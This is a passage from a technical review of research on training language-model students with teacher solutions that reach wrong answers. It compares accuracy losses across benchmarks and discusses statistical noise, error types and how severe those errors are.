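Yu and colleagues tested more student models and used shorter traces, about 1,300 tokens on average. They used Qwen3-4B as the teacher to generate 22,222 solutions with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong answers, then trained four students separately on each set. The table gives the students' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and on three other tests, one each for general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming.

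| Student | Mathematics: untrained / correct / wrong | Other subjects: untrained / correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 / 26.5 / 25.9 | 17.1 / 23.5 / 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 / 42.8 / 43.2 | 27.4 / 37.3 / 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 / 39.2 / 38.0 | 23.7 / 34.7 / 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 / 29.2 / 26.7 | 25.7 / 32.2 / 31.3 |

The average penalty for training on wrong-answer solutions was about 1 point in mathematics. In the other subjects, students trained on them did slightly better on average. Across the standard loss and the alternative loss $-p$, wrong-only training kept 94.7 percent of the gain in mathematics. The Llama student with the standard loss kept the least, at 79 percent.

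The untrained students scored so low partly because they were unreliable. The smallest one averaged only 6.9 percent on the mathematics problems with a single attempt, but with 16 attempts at each problem it solved 50.5 percent at least once. Correct-only training raised the 16-attempt figure to 57.5 percent, and wrong-only training raised it to 56.1 percent. Training therefore mostly made the student more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. This fits the Behavioral Hypothesis, but it also means part of the gain may come from simple habits, such as finishing a solution and stating the answer clearly, which wrong-answer solutions teach equally well.

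Changing the teacher made little difference to the accuracy loss. With Gemma3-12B-it as the teacher, two students lost 0.6 and 0.1 points in mathematics. With Qwen3-4B in its thinking mode, which produces much longer traces, they lost 0.5 and 2.1 points. When the training problems came from science instead of mathematics, the same two students lost less than a point on the mathematics benchmarks after wrong-only training, and their average on other benchmarks rose by less than a point.

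The variety of problems also made little difference. Yu and colleagues compared training on 128 sampled solutions to each of 500 problems with training on 4 solutions to each of 16,000 problems, keeping only correct answers in both sets. Each of the four students' average scores differed by at most 1.2 points between the two sets. This suggests that the students weren't mainly learning facts, because a wider range of problems should have given them more to learn.

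If students imitate wrong solutions, as the argument for filtering holds, the harm should be greatest on the training problems themselves. A student that imitated perfectly would get all of them wrong. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1 percent of these problems before training, 34.6 percent after training on wrong solutions to them, and 36.4 percent after training on correct solutions instead. The students clearly did not just reproduce what they had seen. But they had little chance to memorize errors, because they saw each solution only three times and the wrong solutions to a problem can have different answers.

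The models in these comparisons were trained on wrong-answer solutions alone, which few developers would do. Yu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to practice, adding wrong-answer solutions to correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4 percent in mathematics after training on 512 correct-answer solutions, and 26.4 percent when 2,560 wrong-answer solutions were added. Discarding the wrong-answer solutions would therefore have lowered the average by 6 points, even though they made up five sixths of the mixed set.

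The mixed set was also six times as large. Because both students went through their data 15 times, the student with the mixed set received six times as many updates. The experiment shows that a developer with very few correct solutions may do better to keep the wrong ones too, although the benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions rose towards 5,120, the largest number tested. It does not show how much the student would have gained from longer training on the 512 correct solutions, or from 2,560 additional correct ones.

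### Better transfer to other subjects

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that training on wrong-answer solutions can work better than training on correct ones for problems outside the training subject. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning and, separately, from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then trained five student models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on either correct-answer solutions or an equal number of wrong-answer ones. The table shows the score after wrong-only training minus the score after correct-only training, in points, averaged over the five students.

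| Training problems | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathReasoning | −0.6 | +12.0 | +4.1 |
| MMLU | +2.0 | −2.4 | +1.4 |

In both cases, correct-answer solutions worked better than wrong-answer ones in the training subject but worse in other subjects. Training on both kinds together kept most of the advantage. With the mathematics data, combined training averaged 0.3 points lower in mathematics than correct-only training, but 11.9 points higher in general reasoning.

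Tian and colleagues explain this by the variety of ways in which a solution can go wrong. They sorted the errors into 22 recurring patterns and argue that correct solutions resemble one another more. The training loss fell more slowly on wrong-answer solutions, which they take as a sign that the student was not settling on shortcuts that work in only one subject. They also measured the student's uncertainty at each token by its entropy:

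$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the student assigns to token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. After wrong-only training, entropy was about 36 percent higher in the reasoning traces the students wrote themselves. These traces also contained more words such as "maybe" and "wait". Tian and colleagues interpret this as wider exploration before the student commits to an answer, but caution that entropy alone does not prove it.

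They then used the slower learning to adjust the weight of each solution during training. If $\Delta$ is the fall in a solution's loss since the previous pass through the data, its weight is

$$w = \alpha\left(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Solutions that the student is learning slowly get more weight, and early in training these were mostly wrong-answer ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the combined mathematics data, this raised the mathematics average from 52.7 to 55.2 and general reasoning from 65.6 to 67.3. The method needs no answer check at all.

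However, many of the "wrong" mathematics solutions were probably right. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the error in each of the 3,660 wrong-answer solutions, and it attributed 2,599 of the errors (71 percent) to the evaluation. It labeled the reference answer as wrong in 2,232 cases and the solution's answer as misread by the evaluation program in 367. So many wrong reference answers are plausible for OpenMathReasoning, because Moshkov and colleagues took most of its reference answers from agreement among sampled solutions.

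So the teacher itself made an error in at most 1,061 of the solutions. In one of them, the task is to find a car's average speed from a graph of distance against time. The teacher reads each gridline as 40 miles when it is 20, so it gets 64 miles per hour instead of 32. It checks the total by adding up the hourly distances, but it uses the same misread scale and confirms the wrong figure.

Only 23 percent of the wrong-answer solutions to MMLU problems had evaluation errors, and the advantage in other subjects for that set was 1 to 2 points. The large advantage therefore appeared in the set with the fewest real mistakes, so it is hard to attribute to the variety of those mistakes. It may come from the problems themselves, since those with faulty reference answers could be harder or more ambiguous and could lead the teacher to produce longer, more hesitant reasoning.

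Answer format may also have affected the scores. Before training, the Llama student scored 66.5 percent on MMLU but only 0.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version on which random guessing would score higher. The student was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. Correct-only training on mathematics may have taught students to answer in a form poorly suited to multiple-choice questions.

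### Unmatched problems and mild errors

None of the three comparisons is described as matching correct and wrong solutions problem by problem, so the wrong-answer sets lean towards problems that the teacher found hard. If students learn more from harder problems, this could hide some of the harm from the errors. Yu and colleagues' wrong-answer set was also 16 percent larger than their correct-answer set. However, their students did nearly as well when trained only on problems they could already solve, which reduces the concern about the choice of problems.

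The kind of error in the data is a more serious limitation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their wrong-answer set contains many near-misses, though they do not count them, and that their conclusion applies mainly to such errors. Their teacher model was correct on 46 percent of its attempts, so it was often capable of the right approach. A weaker teacher's wrong solutions might offer much less to learn from.

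Besides the Behavioral Hypothesis, familiarity could also explain a small penalty. Chandra and colleagues point out that model-written solutions resemble what the student would write, which makes them easier to learn from whether or not the answer is right. The Gemma results offer some support for this. When the teacher came from the Gemma family instead of the students' own Qwen family, the benefit of correct-answer solutions fell by about 4 points, far more than the penalty for wrong answers under either teacher. The Gemma solutions may also have been worse in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of familiarity.

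The student models were small or medium-sized, with at most 8 billion parameters in Yu and colleagues' comparisons of correct and wrong solutions and at most 32 billion in the other two studies. Most were also not yet good at working through a problem at length. A student that already does this well gains less from the examples, so the errors in them may matter more. This could partly explain the large loss Shen and colleagues found, since their student already solved 89 percent of the MATH test before fine-tuning.

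## Whether the loss is larger on harder benchmarks

Training on wrong-answer solutions lowered students' accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 40 points or more. One possible explanation is that the loss is small on easy benchmarks and large on hard ones. Chandra and colleagues describe their results in roughly these terms. They found no clear loss on grade-school word problems but a large one on Countdown, which they call a harder task.

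If this conditional view is right, the penalty should rise from the easiest benchmark to the hardest within a single study. Chandra et al., Li et al. and Yu et al. each report separate scores for four or five benchmarks. Besides GSM8K, MATH, Countdown and AIME, the benchmarks include MBPP (short Python programming tasks), AMC23 (an American competition easier than AIME), OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and Minerva Math (university-level quantitative problems).

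The table lists each study's benchmarks from easiest to hardest, judged by the students' accuracy after correct-only training. The figures for Chandra and colleagues are averages over three students, and those for Yu and colleagues are averages over eight combinations of student and loss function. Li and colleagues trained one student.

| Study | Benchmark | Test problems | Accuracy after correct-only training | Penalty for wrong-only training |
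|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | GSM8K | 1,319 | 55.3 | −0.7 |
| | MBPP | 200 | 41.7 | 3.7 |
| | Countdown | 1,000 | 36.0 | 17.7 |
| | MATH | 500 | 32.3 | 0.7 |
| Li and colleagues | MATH | 500 | 89.2 | 0.6 |
| | AMC23 | 40 | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| | OlympiadBench | 675 | 58.5 | 2.4 |
| | AIME 2024 | 30 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | MATH | 2,000 | 66.7 | 1.0 |
| | AMC23 | 40 | 42.1 | 2.3 |
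| | OlympiadBench | 675 | 29.5 | 0.3 |
| | Minerva Math | 272 | 28.8 | 1.3 |
| | AIME 2024 | 30 | 9.1 | −0.4 |

Only two of the thirteen penalties exceed 4 points, the one on Countdown and the one on AIME for Li and colleagues' student. The conditional view depends on these two results. The penalties in Yu and colleagues' study do not rise with difficulty. In Chandra and colleagues' study, MATH was harder for the students than Countdown on average, yet their penalty on MATH was less than 1 point.

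### Human-written, correct and wrong solutions

Chandra and colleagues compared three kinds of training solution. The teacher, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers randomly picked one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The third kind was the human-written solution that comes with each benchmark except Countdown, which has none. The table gives each student's best test accuracy during training.

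| Benchmark | Gemma-2-2B: human / correct / wrong | Llama-3.1-8B: human / correct / wrong | Qwen2.5-1.5B: human / correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29 / 38 / 40 | 39 / 58 / 59 | 70 / 70 / 69 |
| MBPP | 22 / 29 / 26 | 40 / 49 / 43 | 28 / 47 / 45 |
| MATH | 17 / 23 / 19 | 19 / 22 / 23 | 56 / 52 / 53 |
| Countdown | none / 36 / 16 | none / 38 / 21 | none / 34 / 18 |

On GSM8K, student models trained on wrong solutions scored within 2 points of those trained on correct ones. The standard error of such a difference is also about 2 points, so the slightly higher scores that two of the students got with wrong solutions could easily be due to chance.

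The results on MATH are mixed. Gemma-2-2B scored 4 points lower when trained on wrong solutions instead of correct ones, and Gemma-2-9B scored 2 points lower, but Llama and Qwen each scored 1 point higher. The gap for Gemma-2-2B also appears in the average over five runs with different random seeds, which was 22.3 percent with correct solutions and 18.3 percent with wrong ones. When the three students trained on their own solutions instead of the teacher's, they scored 1 to 4 points lower with wrong solutions than with correct ones.

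The MBPP penalties of 3, 6 and 2 points are all in the same direction, but the test has only 200 tasks. Llama's 6-point penalty amounts to 12 tasks, with a standard error of about 5 points.

On Countdown, students trained only on wrong solutions scored 20, 17 and 16 points lower than those trained only on correct ones. With 1,000 test puzzles, the standard error is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Without fine-tuning, and with four worked examples in the prompt, the students solved 6, 16 and 9 percent of the puzzles. Wrong-only training still raised these scores, by 23 to 36 percent as much as correct-only training did.

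Reporting the best score during training favors models whose accuracy swings widely. On MATH, Llama's best score was 1 point higher when it was trained on wrong solutions, but its average score over training was 3 points lower (15 against 18 percent). The Countdown result holds whether the best or the average score is used, because the average scores also differ by 13 to 17 points.

The difference in training set size is a more serious problem. The GSM8K sets had only 594 solutions each, against 7,131 for Countdown. Gemma-2-2B went through its data ten times in batches of 64, which gives about 93 updates on GSM8K and 1,114 on Countdown. The GSM8K student models may have stopped training before the errors could do much harm. The GSM8K problems also differed between the correct and incorrect sets, since the incorrect solutions came from the few problems that the teacher ever failed, while the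 correct ones were a random sample.

However, training set size does not explain why Countdown differs from MATH. The MATH sets contained about 6,000 solutions each, nearly as many as the Countdown sets, and the accuracy loss on MATH was still small in percentage points.

Measuring the loss in percentage points may understate it on MATH, because the students had little to gain there. With examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B solved 17 percent of the MATH test before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on correct solutions raised this to 23 percent, while wrong solutions raised it to 19, so two thirds of the gain was lost. The same share was lost on Countdown, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 6 percent to 36 with correct solutions and to 16 with wrong ones. Llama and Qwen show no such loss on MATH, so this result holds only for Gemma.

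### Rewriting human solutions in the teacher's words

In seven of nine comparisons, students trained on the teacher's wrong solutions did better than students trained on correct human-written ones. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the familiarity of model-written text. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had a training loss of 0.86 on the human solutions, 0.57 on the teacher's correct solutions and 0.58 on its wrong ones. The teacher's correct and wrong solutions were about equally familiar, so familiarity does not explain the difference in accuracy between students trained on each.

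To test the effect of familiarity separately, Chandra and colleagues had the teacher reword the human solutions without changing the steps, so every solution stayed correct. On MATH, the reworded solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 17 to 20 percent and Gemma-2-9B's from 30 to 37 percent. Gemma-2-9B reached only 34 percent with the teacher's own correct solutions.

The effect was largest for Qwen on MBPP. Qwen scored 28 percent after training on human solutions, 46 percent on the rewritten ones, 47 percent on the teacher's correct solutions and 45 percent on the teacher's wrong ones. Rewording the human solutions therefore raised accuracy by 18 points, while the teacher's correct solutions gave a score 2 points higher than its wrong ones.

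It is less clear that familiarity caused the gain. On MATH, rewriting the human solutions lowered their perplexity, a measure of how poorly the student model predicts the text, only from 3.996 to 3.873. That is a small change for a gain of 3 to 7 points. The rewritten solutions may also have taught a more useful format. In one published example, the rewritten solution ends with the exact answer sentence specified in the prompt, and the human solution does not.

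*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect on students' existing abilities. The researchers had another model correct students' failed attempts at hard problems with as few changes as possible. Their measure of how well students kept other abilities was 0.916 after training on these corrections, but 0.744 after training on reference solutions, which are just as correct but further from the students' own writing.

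Familiarity does not explain the Countdown gap, however, because the same teacher wrote both sets.

### Three problems on AIME

Li and colleagues' results come closest to the pattern the conditional view predicts. Their penalties, from the easiest benchmark to the hardest, are 0.6, 0, 2.4 and 10 points. The hardest benchmark, AIME, accounts for three quarters of their average penalty, and the average over the other three is 1 point.

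On AIME, however, the student trained on correct solutions solved 12 of the 30 problems, and the student trained on wrong solutions solved 9. Treating each problem as an independent trial gives a standard error for the difference of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 points, which is more than the penalty itself.

This formula can overstate the uncertainty, because both students took the same test and probably solved many of the same problems. In the most favorable case, the better student solved all nine problems that the other solved, plus three more. Even then, if two equally good students differed on three problems, there would be a one in four chance that the same student solved all three.

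The same caution applies to the other benchmarks. The standard error is about 9 points on AMC23, 2 points on MATH, and nearly 3 points on OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems according to *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025). None of the four penalties is larger than its standard error.

Other scores in the same study show that AIME results can easily move by two or three problems. When Li and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the digits in the correct solutions with random ones, the student scored 30.0 percent on AIME. When they replaced 50 percent, it scored 36.7 percent. More random digits are unlikely to help, so the difference is probably noise. Li and colleagues also trained the same student on 17,000 correct solutions from the same teacher, including some to programming problems, and it scored 33.3 percent, only one problem more than the student trained on wrong solutions.

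Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Accuracy varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, with the most variation on AIME 2024 and AMC23. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Li and colleagues' AIME scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems, as scores from a single run would.

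Small tests can also mislead in the other direction, by making filtering look harmful on hard problems. In *Hint Tuning*, a student trained on the unfiltered set beat one trained on the correct-answer subset by 50.0 to 43.3 percent on AIME 2025 and by 53.3 to 33.3 percent on HMMT 2025, two competitions with 30 problems each. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same unfiltered student scored 59.4 percent on AIME but only 32.7 percent on HMMT, so its 20-point advantage on HMMT was probably luck.

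### Averaging over repeated attempts

Yu and colleagues reduced this noise by sampling 16 solutions to every test problem and averaging the results. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) gives an approximate formula for the variance of such an average:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Qk}$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy, $Q$ is the number of problems and $k$ is the number of attempts per problem. At 9 percent accuracy on AIME with 16 attempts per problem, the standard error is 1.3 points for one student and 1.9 points for the difference between two students. *The Markovian Thinker* warns that this is still too imprecise for ranking models on AIME.

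However, Yu and colleagues compared correct and wrong solutions eight times, with four students and two loss functions. Averaging the eight comparisons lowers the standard error to about 0.7 points, and estimating it from the spread of the eight differences gives the same figure. The table shows each student's score after wrong-only training minus its score after correct-only training.

| Student and loss | AIME 2024 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | MATH |
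|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, standard loss | −2.3 | −1.3 | 0.0 | +2.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, loss $-p$ | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, standard loss | +2.7 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, loss $-p$ | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −3.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard loss | −1.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, loss $-p$ | 0.0 | −1.6 | +0.1 | −3.7 | +1.0 |
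| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, standard loss | +1.1 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −4.7 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, loss $-p$ | +3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 | −4.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | +0.4 | −1.3 | −0.3 | −2.3 | −1.0 |

On AIME, the hardest of the five tests, training on wrong solutions gave slightly higher accuracy on average. The largest penalty is on AMC23, which is neither the hardest nor the easiest. The penalty on Minerva Math is only about a point, but it is the most consistent, with correct solutions doing better in seven of the eight comparisons. On MATH, the average penalty is 1.0 points, but it would be 0.4 without the comparison that uses the Llama student and the standard loss function.

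Two further checks give the same result. When an AIME problem counts as solved if any of the 16 attempts succeeds, students solved 25.8 percent of problems after training only on correct solutions and 27.5 percent after training only on wrong ones. On AIME 2026, a newer set of problems, the four students trained with the standard loss function averaged 5.5 percent after training on correct solutions and 5.6 percent after training on wrong ones. With the alternative loss function, the averages were 6.2 and 7.1 percent.

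These students were weak at AIME, which limits how large a penalty could appear. Correct-only training raised their average on the 2024 test from 2.9 to 9.1 percent, so a student that gained nothing from wrong solutions would have shown a penalty of only about 6 points. The data are still precise enough that a real penalty of more than about 1 point, or 15 percent of the gain from correct-only training, is unlikely.

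Li and colleagues' student was far stronger and trained on longer traces, so training on incorrect reasoning could lower its accuracy more. Training on only correct traces raised its AIME score by 23 points. Both studies are compatible with a true loss of several points for such a student. Testing for that loss would require many more attempts per problem, and preferably more than 30 problems.

### What sets Countdown apart

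The AIME result is too uncertain to count, so Countdown is the only remaining benchmark with a large penalty, and its difficulty ranking is ambiguous. Before training, none of the three students could solve any Countdown puzzles without examples, and Countdown was harder than MATH for Gemma-2-2B and Llama. After correct-only training, those two students solved a larger share of the Countdown puzzles than of the MATH problems.

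Low initial accuracy does not always lead to a large loss. Without examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B solved 9 percent of GSM8K and Llama solved 4 percent, but neither lost accuracy there from training on wrong solutions. With four examples, they solved 25 and 39 percent, so they may have had the necessary skills and lacked only the right form of response. On Countdown, examples raised their accuracy to only 6 and 16 percent.

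The type of task may matter more. A Countdown solution has to hit an exact target, and nearly all the difficulty is in finding a combination that does. In one of Chandra and colleagues' examples, the numbers are 50, 42, 63 and 86 and the target is 57. The correct solution finds (86 − 50) + 63 − 42 = 57. The incorrect one identifies 63 − 6 as a way to reach the target, fails to make 6, and submits 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31. A student model trained on the incorrect solution learns to follow the rules and finish with an answer, but it gets no example of a successful search.

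A wrong solution to a word problem can contain much more of what the student needs. In another example, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags and then loses half of one bag. The teacher gets the first three of its four steps right, finding 6 kilos per bag, 3 kilos lost and 3 kilos left in the torn bag. It then counts the three full bags as 3 kilos each and answers 12 instead of 21.

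Gandhi and colleagues found no penalty on Countdown when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. In a similar comparison with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) reports two final accuracies only 3 points apart. Reinforcement learning can supply the successful searches that the wrong solutions lack. The large penalty therefore applies to supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, not to the puzzle in general.

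The loss can be large even on an easy benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* used a program to insert errors into human-written solutions to GSM8K, drawn from a set of 6,913. In most versions, the program changed one equation and carried the wrong result through the later steps. The researchers trained OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on sets with different shares of corrupted solutions. With two attempts allowed per problem, its accuracy fell from 43.6 percent when no solutions were corrupted to an average of 13.8 percent when all of them were.

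That is a loss of 30 points on the same benchmark where Chandra and colleagues found none. The student was smaller, the training set was nearly twelve times as large, and the errors were inserted by a program rather than made by a capable teacher. Shen and colleagues' unfiltered data also greatly reduced accuracy on both MATH and the much harder AIME 2025. In both studies, the training data could explain the size of the loss, as well as the difficulty of the test.

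## How many errors the data contains and how serious they are

A "wrong answer" can be a nearly correct solution, a solution whose method could not work, a solution with errors inserted by a program, or even a correct solution marked wrong because the reference answer is faulty. Studies that found small losses in accuracy often used different kinds of wrong answer from studies that found large losses, so results for one kind may not apply to another.

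### What goes wrong in a wrong-answer solution

Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with wrong answers from each of two teacher models. Six of the solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT and seven from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had only minor problems, and the rest were wrong throughout.

One of the milder errors is in a solution to a problem about choosing four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin. The choice must include English and at least one mathematics course. The teacher correctly splits the problem into three cases: both mathematics courses, only Algebra, and only Geometry. It correctly finds three choices for the first case. Each of the other cases also has three choices, since two of the three remaining courses must be picked, but the teacher counts six. Its total is therefore 15 instead of 9. A student that imitates this solution learns a correct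 way to split the problem but an incorrect way to count the choices in two of the cases.

Arithmetic slips are sometimes only a small share of the errors. Of the 1,061 mathematics solutions in which the teacher may have erred, Tian and colleagues' labeling model attributed 435 to misunderstanding, 195 to faulty logic and only 27 to calculation. On MMLU, logical errors accounted for 4,116 of the 6,673 solutions that remain after excluding evaluation errors. These labels give the cause of an error but not its extent. A teacher that misreads the scale of a graph can still use the right method throughout, whereas a logical error in the first line can make the rest of the solution useless.

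Researchers can also change the mix of errors on purpose. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), ordinary solutions with wrong answers contained mostly logical errors. The researchers trained a model to write more plausible wrong solutions, which contained mostly errors of knowledge, such as a misapplied theorem in an otherwise coherent argument. They used these solutions as rejected examples in preference training, where the student model must make finer distinctions to reject a subtle mistake than an obvious one.

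### Hard problems with many wrong answers

He and colleagues asked whether a teacher of limited ability should supply error-prone solutions to hard problems or more reliable solutions to easier ones. They collected 42,274 hard problems, mostly from high school competitions and college entrance exams. GPT-4o-mini broke each one into two or three subtasks, of which 67,328 remained after filtering. In one hard problem, for example, the solver must find the formulas of two number sequences and then the sum of a third sequence built from them. In one of its subtasks, the solver is given the first sequence's first term and common difference and has to find only that sequence's formula.

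Every problem had both a correct and a wrong solution, so He and colleagues could raise the outcome error rate from 0 to 100 percent without changing the problems. Many other comparisons are weaker because their correct and incorrect solutions are for different problems. The student model was Llama-3-8B, which they had first trained on about 164,000 easier problems. They tested it on MATH and four smaller sets of exam and olympiad problems.

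Models trained on hard problems with 90 percent wrong answers scored about 11 points higher on MATH than models trained on subtasks with 10 percent wrong answers, and 16.9 points higher on Gaokao-Mathcloze, a set of 118 questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. On several tests, they also scored higher than models trained on subtasks with no wrong answers.

This result is more about the choice of problems than the harm done by errors. A student trained on subtasks gets no examples of how the parts of a long solution fit together. The hard solutions were also longer, at about 13 steps compared with 6, so the hard set contained over a third more steps even though it had fewer problems.

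The harm from errors can be seen by keeping the problems the same and changing only the outcome error rate. On MATH, the best and worst scores across the eleven error rates differed by 9.4 points for subtasks and 4.6 points for hard problems. Scores did not fall steadily in either case as the error rate rose. With hard problems, the student scored 47.4 percent when 20 percent of the answers were wrong, 47.8 percent when half were wrong, 43.2 percent when 80 percent were wrong and 44.8 percent when 90 percent were wrong.

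The MATH test has 500 problems, so each of these scores has a standard error of about 2 points. Eleven equally good student models could easily differ by 4.6 points from best to worst, so the hard-problem results are compatible with no harm. The larger gap for subtasks is harder to explain by chance.

He and colleagues offer an explanation based on the number of bad steps. In a small sample, wrong solutions to hard problems averaged 1.36 bad steps out of 13.08, or about 10 percent, while wrong solutions to subtasks averaged 1.14 out of 5.96, or 19 percent. One mistake makes up a larger share of a short solution. The researchers also checked 60 of the supposedly wrong solutions to hard problems, and six failed the check, mostly because both the reasoning and the answer were correct.

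### Teachers with similar outcome error rates

Replacing every correct solution with a wrong one therefore raised the hard set's step error rate only to about 12 percent. To test higher step error rates, He and colleagues had four other models solve the same hard problems. These teachers gave wrong answers 82 to 91 percent of the time. The researchers compared each teacher's solutions with the version of the original set that had the closest outcome error rate.

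A student trained on solutions from the August 2024 version of Cohere's Command-R, 87.7 percent of which had wrong answers, scored 32.8 percent on MATH. A student trained on the original set, with 90 percent wrong answers, scored 44.8 percent. The wrong solutions from Command-R had errors in 40.0 percent of their steps, compared with 11.7 percent for those in the original set. A student trained on solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 82 percent of which were wrong, did worse than one trained on a version of the original set in which every answer was wrong.

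The ranking was the same when He and colleagues combined the hard solutions with subtask solutions, 10 percent of which had wrong answers. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent for each of three teachers that supplied the hard solutions.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Command-R, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step error rate of wrong solutions | 11.7 | 30.2 | 62.6 |
| MATH | 46.8 | 31.2 | 24.6 |
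| SAT-Math | 61.0 | 54.5 | 47.7 |
| Gaokao-Mathcloze | 37.3 | 23.7 | 5.1 |
| JEE-Bench | 8.7 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| Olympic-Arena | 19.2 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Average | 34.6 | 26.4 | 17.6 |

The average falls by half from the first teacher to the last, although the share of wrong answers is roughly the same for all three. A developer who measured only that share would have expected the three students to perform similarly.

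These teachers differ most obviously in their step error rates, but weaker models may also explain less, write in a style that is harder for the student to learn, or make the same mistake on many problems. Their correct solutions may be worse too. The step error rates come from small samples, and He and colleagues are inconsistent about whether GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-4o wrote the original wrong solutions. They suggest adding bad steps to a single teacher's solutions as a cleaner test.

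### Deliberately flawed solutions

Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B-IT, the teacher in their main comparison, to write completely flawed solutions to the MATH training problems, and kept only those with wrong final answers. They mixed these in different proportions with the teacher's solutions that reached the correct answer, and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

| Training data | Accuracy on MATH (percent) |
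|---|---|
| None, no examples in the prompt | 12 |
| Correct-answer solutions | 23 |
| 25 percent flawed | 18 |
| 50 percent flawed | 14 |
| 75 percent flawed | 12 |
| 100 percent flawed | 8 |
| Ordinary wrong-answer solutions | 19 |

The ordinary wrong-answer solutions and the fully flawed ones both have an outcome error rate of 100 percent, but the student scored 11 points higher after training on the ordinary ones. Training on those raised its score from where it started, while training on the fully flawed ones lowered it. Style and familiarity can't account for much of this gap, because the same teacher wrote both sets and the student's training loss at the start was almost identical, at 0.58 and 0.59.

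One of the flawed solutions shows how extreme the errors were. The problem says that 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many lemons make 4 gallons. The correct answer is 3. The teacher divides 24 by 32, multiplies by the square root of 24, multiplies by 4 and then divides by the cube root of 4, which gives 9.26. The arithmetic is roughly right, but the method makes no sense. A real teacher would rarely write this unless asked to, so the experiment gives roughly an upper limit on the damage.

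Chandra and colleagues describe the student as tolerant of moderate error because, with 25 percent of its training solutions flawed, it still matched the 17 percent scored by a student trained on human-written solutions. The correct-answer set is the better comparison for a developer deciding whether to filter. Compared with training on that set, making 25 percent of the solutions flawed lowered the score by 5 points, a third of the loss from making all of them flawed, so the student had little tolerance for even small amounts of bad method.

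### Errors that carry forward

An error also does more or less harm depending on what happens after it. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, distinguished errors that stay in one place from errors that affect the rest of the calculation. Suppose a solution adds 4, 3, 5 and 6, and the first result comes out as 9 instead of 7:

- Local error: 4 + 3 = 9, 7 + 5 = 12, 12 + 6 = 18.
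- Carried-forward error: 4 + 3 = 9, 9 + 5 = 14, 14 + 6 = 20.

Havrilla and Iyer wrote programs that solve arithmetic problems and print each step, which let them control the errors exactly. To create local errors, which they call static noise, they changed digits after the program had finished. To create errors that carry forward, which they call dynamic noise, they changed values while the program was running, so that later steps used the wrong numbers. They then fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 solutions for each task.

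With local noise, the student learned addition perfectly even when every solution was corrupted and 70 percent of the digits had been changed. It failed only when about 90 percent were changed. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results for random digits. With carried-forward noise, a rate above 50 percent destroyed performance on every task. Finding the median of a list was even more sensitive to noise, because above 30 percent the student could not reliably learn to divide by two.

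Havrilla and Iyer attribute this to the student's ability to use several earlier steps to predict the next one. If only one step is wrong, the correct steps around it outweigh it. When an error is carried forward, the later steps follow from it, so the student has fewer reliable steps to learn from.

However, equal noise rates do not mean equal numbers of wrong values. If each step has a probability $q$ of introducing an error, the value at step $k$ is free of error with probability

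$$1-q \quad \text{(local)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad (1-q)^k \quad \text{(carried forward)}$$

ignoring errors that happen to cancel. With $q = 0.1$ and ten steps, the last value is sound 90 percent of the time in the local case and 35 percent of the time in the other. The experiments show that a carried-forward slip does more damage than a local one, but part of the reason is simply that it produces more wrong numbers.

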